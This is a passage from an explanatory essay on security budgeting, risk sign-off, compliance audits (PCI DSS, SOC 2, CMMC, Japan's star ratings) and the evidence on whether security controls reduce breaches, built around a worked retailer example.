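Signers who fear liability can also respond by writing less down. Industry leaders feared that the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and discourage CISOs from documenting weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. The firm would then carry the same risks without a record of having accepted them. New York's alternative filing partly avoids this, because a CISO who can admit a gap and give a date for closing it has less reason to hide it. A rule that punished people for missing records, rather than for what their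 records contain, would also encourage documentation.

### Moving the blame or moving the decision

Critics of sign-off doubt that it protects even the person who asks for it. Ranum, in *The Anatomy of Security Disasters*, an essay based on a 2009 talk, describes security experts who try to cover themselves by making managers "own the decision". In his experience this almost never works. After a disaster, senior managers usually claim that nobody fully informed them and that they would otherwise never have approved the plan. He recalls managers asking why nobody had told them, until somebody pointed out that their addresses were on the emails. The blame most often falls on a mid-level security manager, who is also most likely to have received the original warnings.

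Ranum also complains that sign-off comes too late. By the time a plan reaches the security team, people have spent money on it and feel attached to it, so the team can only add compensating controls that make a bad idea look less bad. He describes an executive who asked the security team about a project, received a clear report against it, and then asked the web designers, who called it a great idea. Months later the security team received a finished prototype to review. One of Ranum's clients introduced a formal security sign-off for new designs, but in Ranum's view it only added a delay for paperwork.

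He also questions whether executives really own their risks. A skydiver who skimps on a parachute suffers the consequences personally, while an executive can usually leave with a generous payment and join another company. The head of online sales could also leave before a breach happens. If they stay for three years, the chance that the old server causes a breach in that time is about 6%, and their successor takes on the remaining risk.

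Michal Zalewski, whose criticism of risk management came up earlier, later wrote *How security teams fail* under the name lcamtuf. He describes security teams that come to see themselves as the only responsible people in the company, write alarming memos and ask executives to "ceremonially" accept risk. Executives then conclude that the security team always cries wolf, and other departments avoid it. He also describes teams that report a serious gap in the hope of getting more staff. When they do not get them, they assume that the company has deliberately chosen its current level of security, although the executives may never have considered the question.

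Both men draw on long careers, but Ranum bases his account on dozens of disasters he was involved in. These probably don't include projects where a manager read the form, changed their mind and paid for the repair. His examples show that a signature often fails to protect the security team, but not how often it leads to a better decision.

The reply to both is that somebody has to decide, and the business owner is a better choice than the alternatives. The CISO does not know how much a week without online orders would cost in December, and has no authority to move money from advertising to servers. If the CISO alone could refuse exceptions, the retailer would probably spend too much on security or stop telling the CISO about its projects. If nobody had to sign, the retailer would accept the same risk without discussing it. On this view, sign-off is meant to make the person who benefits from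 the risk consider what it could cost.

For risk acceptance to work, the risk owner needs an honest estimate, a repair they could pay for, and the freedom to refuse. OPM's officials extended authorisations without an assessment. SolarWinds' engineers requested risk acceptance because they had no capacity for repairs. In both cases, the person approving the risk lacked the information or the alternatives to make much of a choice.

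Ranum's own remedy is similar to this reply. The best organisations he has worked with had senior managers who asked direct questions about security and rejected vague answers, and security managers who warned them early when a project would end badly. Before buying the old server's replacement, the retailer's head of online sales could ask how long the maker will supply updates and budget for the next replacement. The firm would then have the money ready when the updates stop, and would need fewer exceptions.

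To check whether its own sign-offs affect decisions, the retailer could also count how many of last year's requests the owner signed unchanged, and how many led the owner to pay for a repair, shorten the exception or refuse it. If the owner signed all of them unchanged, say 40 out of 40, the forms probably aren't affecting decisions, and the retailer should change who sees them or what they contain.

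## Compliance and audits as the working goal

The retailer's managers can decide for themselves whether to accept most risks, but the bank that handles its card payments requires the firm to protect customers' card numbers by following the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and to show every year that it does. The executives Moore and colleagues interviewed named compliance as one of their two main reasons for spending on security. Compliance is an attractive goal because a firm can reach it. An assessor can tell the retailer that it meets all but six of the requirements on a list, although nobody can say when it is secure.

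### How the card standard works

In 2006, five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, set up the council that writes PCI DSS. The council leaves enforcement to the card companies, which act through the banks. A bank can pass fines on to a shop or stop processing its payments.

The standard breaks the aim of protecting card data into 12 broad requirements, each made up of narrower ones that somebody can check. The rules on access, for example, require multi-factor login for everyone who enters the part of the network that holds card data. The rules on software safety require firms to install fixes for critical flaws within a month.

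Retailers that take more than six million payments a year on one brand of card generally need a full assessment. Smaller ones can usually complete a self-assessment questionnaire, unless their bank requires more. Suppose the retailer takes three million payments a year, and its bank asks for an outside assessor after a competitor's breach. The retailer chooses and pays the assessor, who reads its policies, interviews staff and inspects the settings on a sample of machines. If the retailer has 40 shops with the same equipment, the assessor might visit five. An approved company also scans the retailer's internet-facing systems every three months, and testers attack its network at least once a year.

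At the end of the assessment, the assessor and the retailer sign a statement that the systems assessed met the requirements. The statement does not give the probability of a breach or cover systems left out of the assessment.

### The retailer's scope

The retailer decides which systems the standard applies to, and the assessor checks that decision. The standard covers every system that stores, processes or transmits card data, and any other system that connects to those or could affect their security.

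| System | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Card terminals in the shops | Yes | They read card numbers |
| Online checkout and card database | Yes | They process and store card numbers |
| Old order server | Yes | It can reach the card database |
| Firewalls and login system | Yes | They protect the card systems |
| Warehouse and payroll systems | Not if a firewall isolates them | They hold no card data |

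Suppose the retailer has 500 machines and keeping each one compliant with the standard costs $1,500 a year. If they can all connect to each other, all 500 are in scope and compliance costs $750,000 a year, three-quarters of the security budget. If firewalls confine card data to 80 machines, the cost falls to $120,000.

Some ways of shrinking the scope also reduce risk. The firewalls would slow down an intruder who got in through the warehouse. The retailer could also send online customers to a payment page run by a specialist firm, so that their card numbers never reach its own systems. Its questionnaire would be much shorter, and a gang would find less to steal. But the retailer could also save money by wrongly deciding that an administrator's laptop does not connect to the card systems, which would not reduce the risk at all.

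The scope also affects which purchases the finance chief will approve. The CISO's gap list included a login system and better backups. PCI DSS requires multi-factor login for the card systems, so the CISO can say that the bank insists on at least part of the login system. Almost nothing in the standard requires better backups of the warehouse system. Yet if ransomware shut the warehouse for a week, it could interrupt nearly $4 million of sales without exposing any card numbers.

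### What a SOC 2 report covers

The retailer also relies on other firms' audits. The cloud company that hosts its card database might send it a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's report on the controls at a service provider. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the standards for these reports. *GruntWorx Completes SOC 2 Type 2 Examination* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a typical example, in which an independent accounting firm examined a software company under those standards.

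SOC 2 is less prescriptive than PCI DSS. The AICPA publishes broad criteria for security, which every report covers, and optional criteria for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A cloud company describes its own system and chooses controls to meet the criteria. One company might promise to remove a departing employee's access within a day and another within a week, and the auditor tests each company against its own promise.

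A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year, which the auditor tests by sampling. Suppose 200 people left the cloud company during the year and four of them still have working accounts. An auditor who checks 25 of the 200 at random has a 58% chance of missing all four, though an intruder needs only one.

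The auditor gives an opinion that the controls provided reasonable assurance of meeting the criteria, and lists any tests that failed. The opinion covers only the audit period and the services in the company's description. The report also lists what customers must do themselves. If the retailer never removes former staff from the cloud system, a former employee could read the card database even though the cloud company's report shows no failed tests. Somebody at the retailer therefore has to read the whole report, rather than file it as proof that the supplier is safe.

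### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

A cloud company pays its own SOC 2 auditor, and a retailer pays its own payment card security assessor. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client to a more lenient one. Those who rely on the result, such as the retailer's bank, seldom see how carefully the auditor or assessor did the work.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged sites for certification, with sites that did not. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, according to a separate service that tested websites for harmful behaviour. Lenient checks probably made the seal most attractive to sites that had the most trouble earning trust in other ways. Security audits are usually more demanding than this privacy certification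 was, but the incentives are similar.

In March 2026 an anonymous online post criticised Delve, a company that helps others obtain SOC 2 reports. Delve replied that it did not conduct audits or issue "fake" reports, according to TechInformed. It said independent licensed auditors issued the reports, and customers could bring their own auditor or use one from its network. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits. None of this shows that any report was false, but an auditor who gets work through a compliance company has an extra reason to keep that company happy.

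RISCPoint's August 2026 press release, *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment*, compared the SOC 2 industry to the accounting firm that collapsed after auditing the energy company Enron. RISCPoint works in compliance and would benefit if buyers became choosier about auditors, so the comparison is better evidence of unease in the trade than of widespread fraud.

### Breaches at certified firms

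Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for other businesses, passed its PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that intruders had been collecting card numbers from its network. US prosecutors later put the number stolen at about 130 million.

Target passed its card-security audit in September 2013. About two months later, attackers began stealing card numbers from its tills, eventually taking about 40 million. They had entered its network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor, which used Target's supplier systems and had nothing to do with card payments. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded in 2014 that Target appeared to have failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. When a firm leaves the rest of its network out of an audit's scope, it relies on firewalls to keep that part separate from its card systems.

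In 2009 Ellen Richey, a Visa executive, defended the card industry's standard by saying that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. This may often be true, since firms do fall out of compliance between yearly assessments. But investigators search a breached firm far more thoroughly than an assessor who samples five shops out of 40, and with a list of requirements this long they will usually find a failure. To show that compliance prevents breaches, somebody would have to investigate unbreached firms just as thoroughly and find fewer failures. Without that comparison, the industry's claim resembles the ones Herley criticised, because any breach at a certified firm can be explained by saying that the firm was not really compliant.

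LiteLLM, a free tool that many AI developers build into their software, was advertising a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification on its website when attackers added malicious code to it in March 2026, TechInformed reports. The attackers had first tampered with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM's build system installed the altered version automatically, and the attackers used it to publish two infected versions of LiteLLM (SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, 2026). Those versions were available for only 40 minutes. The security company CloudSEK estimated that they reached about 2,500 organisations, but it inferred that figure from indirect evidence and asked for independent checks.

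The SOC 2 criteria are relevant to this kind of attack. Bastion's *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack*, a compliance vendor's guide, interprets one of them as requiring a firm to authorise, test and approve changes, including updates to third-party software. A build system that installs each new version automatically seems to skip that step. The auditor may have missed this, or LiteLLM may have left it out of its system description. LiteLLM offered its reports to enterprise customers on request, so most users could not check.

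LiteLLM had a second breach in October. In May, staff had accidentally published a file containing a master key. They removed the file but did not cancel the key, and an attacker used it to take control of the project's code. Users downloaded the infected version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. An auditor could have confirmed that LiteLLM had a procedure for cancelling exposed keys and still missed the one time nobody followed it.

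### Flaws in the lists and in the checking

Cases like these cannot show whether the fault lies with the list or with the way auditors apply it. Researchers have examined both.

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Rock Stevens and colleagues looked for weaknesses that would remain in an organisation that followed a standard perfectly. They examined PCI DSS and the US standards for tax data and the electricity grid, and found 148 problems. Experts at organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of the problems, confirmed 36 in their own systems and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. The researchers also found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard, although software makers have long had ways to receive reports about flaws in their products.

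In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao tested the services that shops use to certify their websites. They built an online shop with 35 flaws that they could switch on and off, then had six of these services scan it. None of the six fully followed the council's scanning guidelines, and some certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The researchers then ran a simple scanner of their own on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have prevented certification.

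These scans are the cheapest part of the process, but they cannot find some problems that a good assessor can. Many small shops never meet an assessor, so their only checks are a questionnaire and a scan.

Customers and insurers sometimes use ratings instead of audits. A rating company scores a firm from the outside, using evidence such as its email settings and the services it exposes to the internet, but keeps the formula secret. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) tries to predict which repairs will raise a firm's score and by how much. The repair that adds the most points may not prevent the most breaches, and an outside scan would not reveal that the retailer's backups do not work.

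### Japan's star ratings

An audit usually ends in a pass or a fail, so the retailer gains nothing with its bank by doing slightly more than the standard requires. Graded schemes are meant to give firms a reason to keep improving. In December 2025 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the government's cybersecurity centre announced a scheme that grades suppliers from three stars to five. A firm can declare that it meets the three-star standard if a security expert confirms this. Four stars require certification by an outside body, and five stars are for fields such as defence and critical infrastructure. A public register lists the results, so suppliers no longer have to answer a different questionnaire for every customer.

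Kanai and Matsuura's model adds sales to the Gordon-Loeb formula. Spending still reduces a firm's expected loss, but each rank in the ratings also gives the firm access to more customers. Holding a rank is worth π × N × θ in extra business, where π is the profit on a deal, N is the number of deals open to a firm of that rank when everybody uses the ratings, and θ is the share of the market that uses them. Unrated firms get no deals from customers who use the ratings.

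In their worked example, a deal brings in 1,000 units of money and the ranks compare as follows.

| Rank | Spending needed | Deals available if everyone uses the ratings | Share of the market at which the rank becomes the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars | 60,000 | 100 | 11% |
| Four stars | 75,000 | 120 | 66% |
| Five stars | 105,000 | 150 | 98% |

Without the ratings, the firm in the example would spend about 38,700. Going up to 60,000 for three stars costs it another 21,300 but reduces its expected loss by only about 10,800. Added sales cover the remaining 10,500 once 11% of the market uses the ratings. The firm then buys more protection than its own risk would justify in order to earn the higher rank.

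Moving from three stars to four is harder to justify. It costs 13,300 after subtracting the value of the extra protection, and it brings in only 20 more deals, worth at most 20,000. The move therefore pays off only if at least two-thirds of the market uses the ratings.

Suppose the government cuts the cost of three stars to 50,000 to encourage firms to join. Firms then join once only 3% of the market uses the ratings, but moving up to four stars costs 20,600, which is more than the extra deals can ever be worth. Every firm stops at three stars, a result that Kanai and Matsuura call the "checkbox compliance trap". Making the ratings compulsory would not remove the trap, because a fine for having no rating gives a firm no reason to get a better one.

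In the model, a cheaper rank also provides less protection, whereas a real subsidy would pay part of the bill for the same work. A real subsidy would therefore make three stars an even better bargain and deepen the trap, provided that firms lose the subsidy when they move up to four stars. If a four-star firm received the same 10,000, the cost of moving up would return to 13,300 and the trap would disappear. A government can therefore avoid the trap by subsidising the first part of the work whichever rank a firm reaches.

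Kanai and Matsuura chose their figures so that the ranks would compete closely, and they assume that all firms are alike, so the percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. But the reasoning applies to any scheme in which the first certificate gives access to most of the market and the next one adds little.

### Choosing among 110 requirements

The US Department of Defense set its initial requirements for contractors too high, and few met them. Since January 2018, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information have had to meet all 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. A 2022 survey found that only about half of contractors had submitted a score for their progress, and that those with a score met 30% of the requirements on average.

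Barnir, Gandal and colleagues (2025), in *A cost-benefit approach to optimizing security precaution adoption*, attribute this mainly to cost. NIST drew the requirements from rules for government systems, without weighing what each one would cost a small firm against what it would achieve. The department also allowed almost no exceptions. Congressional auditors found that the department met only 70–79% of the requirements on its own systems.

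The researchers asked six specialists, each with more than ten years' experience, to score every requirement from 1 to 5 for how much it reduced risk and again for how much it cost. The scoring took each specialist about four hours. For each requirement, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores, averaged the rest, and subtracted the average cost score from the average risk-reduction score to get its "value".

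The 110 requirements had a total value of 86. The best 50 had a total of 72, so a firm could skip 60 requirements and keep 84% of the value. Many of the 50 concern who can log in and what they can reach. The specialists thought 23 of the 110 were not worth their cost. The 44 requirements with the highest benefit, regardless of cost, gave no better value per requirement than all 110, because the most useful measures were often the most expensive.

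Leaving out any one specialist changed the total for the best 50 only slightly, and at least 41 of the 50 stayed the same. This check would not reveal a weakness in subtracting the scores, which assumes that each step on the scale is worth the same. A measure with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 4 then has the same value as one with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. If a 5 prevents 20 times as many breaches as a 2, the first measure may be a much better purchase. Scoring each requirement separately also ignores the possibility that an attacker blocked by one measure may get in through one of the 60 requirements that the firm skipped. Barnir and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and the order of their list is probably more reliable than the 84%.

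A firm that must meet all 110 requirements gets no contract for meeting 50. If it can't afford the whole list, it has little commercial reason to start. A certificate for the best 50 would give small firms a goal they could reach, but Kanai and Matsuura's reasoning suggests that many would stop there unless a fuller certificate brought in more contracts.

The Pentagon had planned stricter checks under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would have required many contractors to get an outside assessment from 10 November 2026. It suspended that phase in July, after government research suggested that the policy would drive many firms out of defence work (SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026) adds that there were too few assessors. The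 110 requirements still apply, but the department now relies on firms' self-assessments and on checks by its own staff.

Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). The record before certification supports part of her view, since contractors had promised for years to meet the requirements and mostly had not. More than half of the 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause, but many came from the firms that would have had to pay. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the current chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the scheme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time, partly because of the threat from advanced AI.

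### The case for compliance

Security teams can get money for compliance that they could not get by arguing about risk. The retailer's CISO asked for $800,000 to reduce the risk of a breach and got $50,000. "The bank will stop our card payments unless we do this" is a much stronger argument, because the finance chief can check it and the consequence is close to certain. Scytale, which sells compliance services, made a similar argument on billboards during New York's technology week in June 2026, warning start-ups that they would lose customers without a SOC 2 report (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI*).

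Security spending can continue after a compliance requirement is paused. After the Pentagon paused Phase 2 of CMMC, most of the defence contractors in a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, were still working towards certification or already had it. Their security spending was largely unchanged (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). They may value the protection or expect the rule to return.

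A list also sets a minimum standard. A small firm with no security specialist doesn't need to estimate the probability of a breach to learn that it should install updates and use multi-factor login. Customers can use it to compare suppliers, and an outsider can check the answers more easily than a CISO's estimate of a 20% risk.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the government launched in 2014, deliberately covers only firewalls, secure settings, updates, control over who can log in, and protection against malicious software. At the basic level, a firm answers a questionnaire and a certifier reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's machines. Certificates last a year, and the government requires one for some of its contracts.

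Researchers at Lancaster University led by Jose Such tested the idea in 2015. They took 200 known flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and examined their effect on networks modelled on those of small firms. An attacker could have used all of them without the scheme's controls, but the controls would have blocked or limited nearly all. The study did not cover undiscovered flaws or callers who persuade staff to reveal passwords. But the NCSC found no new weaknesses behind the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026, so known flaws still matter a great deal.

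The British government also reports that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. That figure probably exaggerates the scheme's effect, because firms that get certified are likely to be more careful in other ways. Only a small percentage of British businesses hold a certificate, so few customers can insist on one and, in Kanai and Matsuura's terms, most firms can still do business without it.

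The retailer could use a short list like this for every system it owns, including the warehouse, and apply PCI DSS only where card data makes it compulsory. The short list would then protect the systems that the card assessor never looks at. The CISO would still have to justify the better backups by the risk they reduce, because Cyber Essentials recommends backups but does not require them.

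## Whether spending reduces breaches

In surveys, firms with more controls often report more breaches, the opposite of what the retailer's CISO would like to show the finance chief to justify the better backups. Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023) analysed 993 Israeli firms in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. With each extra control, a firm was 2.3 percentage points more likely to have dealt with an attack in the past year, even after the researchers allowed for size and industry. They also cite Angst and colleagues, who found that US hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to suffer a breach.

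### Why well-defended firms report more attacks

Many firms buy controls because they have been attacked. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviewed the same organisations twice. Among those that reported an incident with real consequences at the first interview, the rate of adopting all five Cyber Essentials controls by the second was 2.5 times the rate of dropping them. Among those with no incident, the two rates were almost equal. Hajizada and colleagues found the same pattern among ransomware victims.

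A survey that asks about controls and attacks at the same time can therefore make a good control look harmful. Suppose a control halves the yearly chance of a breach from 20% to 10%, and 200 of 1,000 firms have it in January. During the year, 20 of those 200 firms suffer a breach, as do 160 of the other 800. Half of the 160 then buy the control. A survey in December would find this:

| In December | Firms | Breached during the year | Share breached |
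|---|---|---|---|
| With the control | 280 | 100 | 36% |
| Without the control | 720 | 80 | 11% |

The control halved the risk, but the survey makes it look as if it tripled it.

Larger firms buy more controls and also attract more attacks. In the official British figures, DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of the smallest. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), an analysis of Canadian firms, found that large firms were about six percentage points more likely than small ones to report an incident, after allowing for many other differences.

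Firms with better monitoring notice more attacks. The British figures include only attacks that organisations identified and were willing to report. Suppose two retailers each suffer ten intrusions a year and notice two. One then buys a monitoring system that stops four intrusions and detects five of the remaining six. It is now safer, but it reports five intrusions while its competitor still reports two.

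Researchers can adjust for a firm's size fairly easily, but they also need to know when it bought its security controls. Kwon and Johnson, in another hospital study that Gandal and colleagues cite, separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards. Hospitals that had invested beforehand were less likely to suffer a later breach.

### The Israeli study

Gandal and colleagues used a 2020–2021 survey by Israel's statistics bureau and its National Cyber Directorate of 2,500 private firms with more than ten employees, outside agriculture, finance, education and health. Firms had to answer, and 81% did. They reported which of 20 controls they used and whether they had had to handle an attack in the past 12 months, but not when they had adopted the controls.

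To get around this, a government could in principle give extra controls to firms by lottery. Winning a lottery can't be a reaction to an attack, so any later difference between winners and losers would come from the controls. Economists use the term instrumental variable for something that, like the lottery, changes how many controls a firm has without affecting attacks in any other way.

In place of the lottery, Gandal and colleagues used a set of security instructions, more than 140 pages long, that the directorate had published in June 2017. Among the 993 firms that knew about the instructions, they compared the 384 that said they had fully followed them with the other 609. Those 384 had 15.8 controls on average, against 14.7 for the rest, and 42% of them had handled an attack, against 49%. If the extra 1.1 controls caused the whole seven-point gap, each control lowered the share of firms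 that had handled an attack by about six points. After allowing for size, industry and use of the internet, the researchers estimated a reduction of 4.7 points per control.

They also looked at six basic controls: strong password rules, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, encryption, and using only software that its maker still supports. For large firms with high revenue that sell online and use cloud services, they estimated that having all six cut the chance of having to handle an attack from 80% to 42%. Having 18 controls rather than 13 cut it from 81% to 58%.

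The raw figures show where the result comes from:

| Share of firms that handled an attack | Followed the instructions fully | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had all six basic controls | 47% | 65% |
| Lacked at least one | 38% | 41% |

In both columns, firms with all six controls reported more attacks than other firms, which is the original puzzle. But among firms with all six, those that had followed the instructions reported far fewer attacks than those that had not. Gandal and colleagues infer that the firms that followed them had adopted their controls early, while many of the others adopted theirs in response to an attack.

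The 18-point gap may have another explanation. A firm diligent enough to work through 140 pages may also check its settings more often and train its staff better. These habits would prevent attacks even if both groups had the same controls, and the method would wrongly credit the benefit to the number of controls. Gandal and colleagues argue that vigilance affects attacks only through the controls a firm adopts, but the survey data can't be used to test this. They do acknowledge that some firms may have followed the instructions because of an attack, and calculate that this would make their estimate of the benefit too low. The two errors would bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

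The estimate is also imprecise. The published margin of error for the six basic controls gives a 95% range from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of five. If controls had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about 9% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard, though Gandal and colleagues meet it with a test that looks for an effect in one direction only. The model also subtracts the same 38 points for every firm. A small firm with none of the listed risk factors would go from a 26% chance of an attack to minus 12%, so the estimate can't apply to firms like that.

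The retailer also cannot multiply 38 points by its $10 million loss, because the survey question covered attempted attacks as well as successful ones. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an attack, or about 5% of all the firms in the analysis, said it had harmed them. The study is good evidence that controls reduce the number of attacks a firm has to deal with, but much weaker evidence about serious breaches.

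The US National Science Foundation and the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation funded the research. The directorate helped run a survey about its own instructions, so firms might have been tempted to give answers that would please it. Even so, 61% of those that knew about the instructions admitted they had not fully followed them.

### Controls and insurance claims

Insurance claims are a better record of harm than surveys, because a firm that makes a claim has lost money. An insurer that records a firm's controls before selling it a policy can also tell which controls the firm already had and which it bought later.

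Woods and Böhme reviewed academic research on cyber risk in *SoK* (2021). They warned that simple statistics could give spurious results about security, and found that nobody could yet say which measures reduced harm. Woods and Seymour were more optimistic in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), which also included studies by insurers and security companies. They reviewed 18 studies of real organisations, 11 from industry and seven from universities.

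The strongest predictor of incidents was a firm's attack surface, the points where an intruder could try to get in. Firms can reduce it by hardening their systems, for example by switching off services they don't use, but part of it reflects the size of the business. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

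The speed at which firms install security updates came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with one unrepaired critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and that those running software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times as likely. The retailer's old order server runs such software.

The insurance broker Marsh compared claims with customers' answers to a questionnaire about 11 controls. Six of its results were:

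| Control | Chance of a claim without it, relative to the chance with it |
|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
| Tight management of administrator accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 |

Marsh examined each control separately, so each control's estimated effect includes the effects of whatever else careful firms do. The table therefore does not show that a firm adopting both hardening and tight account management would cut its risk sixteenfold. The same problem appears in another study in the review, where 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. Multi-factor login does not restore locked files, so the firms that used it were probably better prepared in other ways.

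Multi-factor login had the smallest effect of Marsh's 11 controls, yet Microsoft found that it cut the risk of a hijacked account by 99%. Both results could be right. If a firm protects 95 of its 100 accounts, an intruder can still use the other five. Marsh's customers may also face more skilled attackers than the average Microsoft account holder. In a 2025 update, Marsh's researchers stressed that firms need to deploy a control comprehensively, according to Insurance Portal's *cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*. The retailer bought its login system for administrators only, which leaves its other accounts without that protection.

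Ransomware victims with backups were no less likely to pay than victims without them, but victims that were able to recover paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for the rest. A CISO would have a stronger case for backups that staff regularly practise restoring than for backups alone.

Most of these figures come from companies with something to sell. Marsh arranges insurance, Coalition sells it along with security services, and Microsoft was evaluating its own login system. Woods and Seymour both list Coalition as an employer, although their article reports no conflict of interest. They acknowledge that a company is unlikely to publish a study showing that its own product failed. They are somewhat reassured that the highest-ranked measures, hardening and prompt updates, are hard to sell. Some reviews had no insurer involved. For example, Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity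 Research gathered studies of controls to build a security assessment for the state's local governments (CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*).

More recent claims involve the same weaknesses. In 2025, attackers entered through remote access services in 87% of the ransomware claims at the insurer At-Bay, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. Woods, who has also read investigators' reports on individual incidents, attributes 40–60% of those incidents to stolen passwords where the firm had not enforced multi-factor login, and most of the rest to flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication (Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*). Investigators trace how an intruder got in, so their reports are better evidence of cause than a correlation,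 but they do not cover firms that avoided a breach.

### The whole budget, a single control and the last dollar

The evidence that security spending works is stronger for particular controls than for the whole budget or the last $50,000 spent. Most of it is correlational, but the correlations for updates and hardening recur across several studies and have an obvious explanation, since an intruder cannot exploit a flaw that the firm has repaired or a service it has switched off.

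How a firm uses a tool may matter as much as whether it has one. Srinivas and Zhang (*How Human-AI Decision Rights Shape Cybersecurity*, 2026) followed 3,006 US firms and inferred from their job advertisements what authority they gave AI. Breach risk rose at firms that let AI act on its own and fell at firms where it advised people. Job advertisements are an indirect measure of a firm's practices, and firms that give AI more freedom may also take more risks elsewhere.

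There is very little evidence about whole budgets. Gandal and colleagues counted firms' controls rather than their spending, and a firm can spend a lot on a few controls. A Gartner analyst writes in FutureCIO's *Spending more on cybersecurity does not up your protection* that some organisations spend heavily and are badly protected while others do well on modest budgets, but offers no data. The insurer Coalition goes further in *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), saying that higher spending "isn't making businesses any safer" because businesses are twice as likely to suffer an incident as five years ago.

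Incidents can rise even when security spending works. If attackers made four times as many attempts and new spending stopped half of them, incidents would double. The insurer Coalition credits better security for a 19% fall in its average claim in 2025, to $116,000 (Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*, 2026). But the average claim at its competitor At-Bay reached a record that year, according to At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026). Trends like these are better evidence about attackers and each insurer's customers than about what security budgets achieve.

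The British longitudinal survey could help, because it follows the same organisations over time. So far, however, the published analysis covers how incidents at the first interview affected controls at the second. The retailer would need to know whether controls at the first interview reduced incidents by the second.

There is almost no evidence on how much the last dollar of security spending reduces breaches. Gandal and colleagues' model assumes that the twentieth control helps as much as the first, so it cannot reveal diminishing returns. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) gives a hint of them by comparing 15 organisations before and after they introduced new controls. Incidents fell by 35% on average, but by only 4–9% at the four financial firms, which probably had strong defences already. The study covered few organisations and had no comparison group, so some of the fall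 may have happened anyway.

Attackers exploit only about 5% of known software flaws, so a firm gets most of the benefit of patching by repairing those first. The US government publishes a free list of flaws that attackers are already using. A firm that has dealt with the flaws on that list should expect much less benefit from paying to repair the rest.

### Whether the retailer can know its own slope

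The best budget in Gordon and Loeb's model depends on how much each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach. At the $432,000 the formula recommended for the retailer, another $100,000 would cut the yearly chance of a breach from 6.3% to about 5.5%. To detect a change that small by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 12,000 similar retailers that spent the extra money and 12,000 that did not, all observed for a year. Israel's compulsory survey, by comparison, had about 2,000 responses from firms of every kind. The retailer therefore cannot measure this effect, and nobody else has measured it.

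A firm can measure a control's effect on events that are more frequent than large breaches. If it extends a login system to all staff, it could start with a random half of them and compare the number of hijacked accounts in each half after a few months. That would show whether the system reduces hijackings at that firm, but not how many $10 million breaches it prevents.

For rare breaches, the CISO can work out how effective a purchase must be to cover its cost. The full login system costs $300,000 a year. If the firm faces a 20% annual chance of a $10 million breach, the system pays for itself by cutting that chance to 17%, a 15% reduction. Marsh's ratio of 1.44 corresponds to 31% fewer claims. The purchase is worthwhile if the login system itself causes about half of that difference, with the rest due to careful firms being more likely to have one, and if the effect is as large for serious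 breaches as for ordinary claims. The finance chief can dispute either assumption without knowing how much each extra dollar of spending reduces risk.

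## Losses that fall on others, and how law and insurance respond

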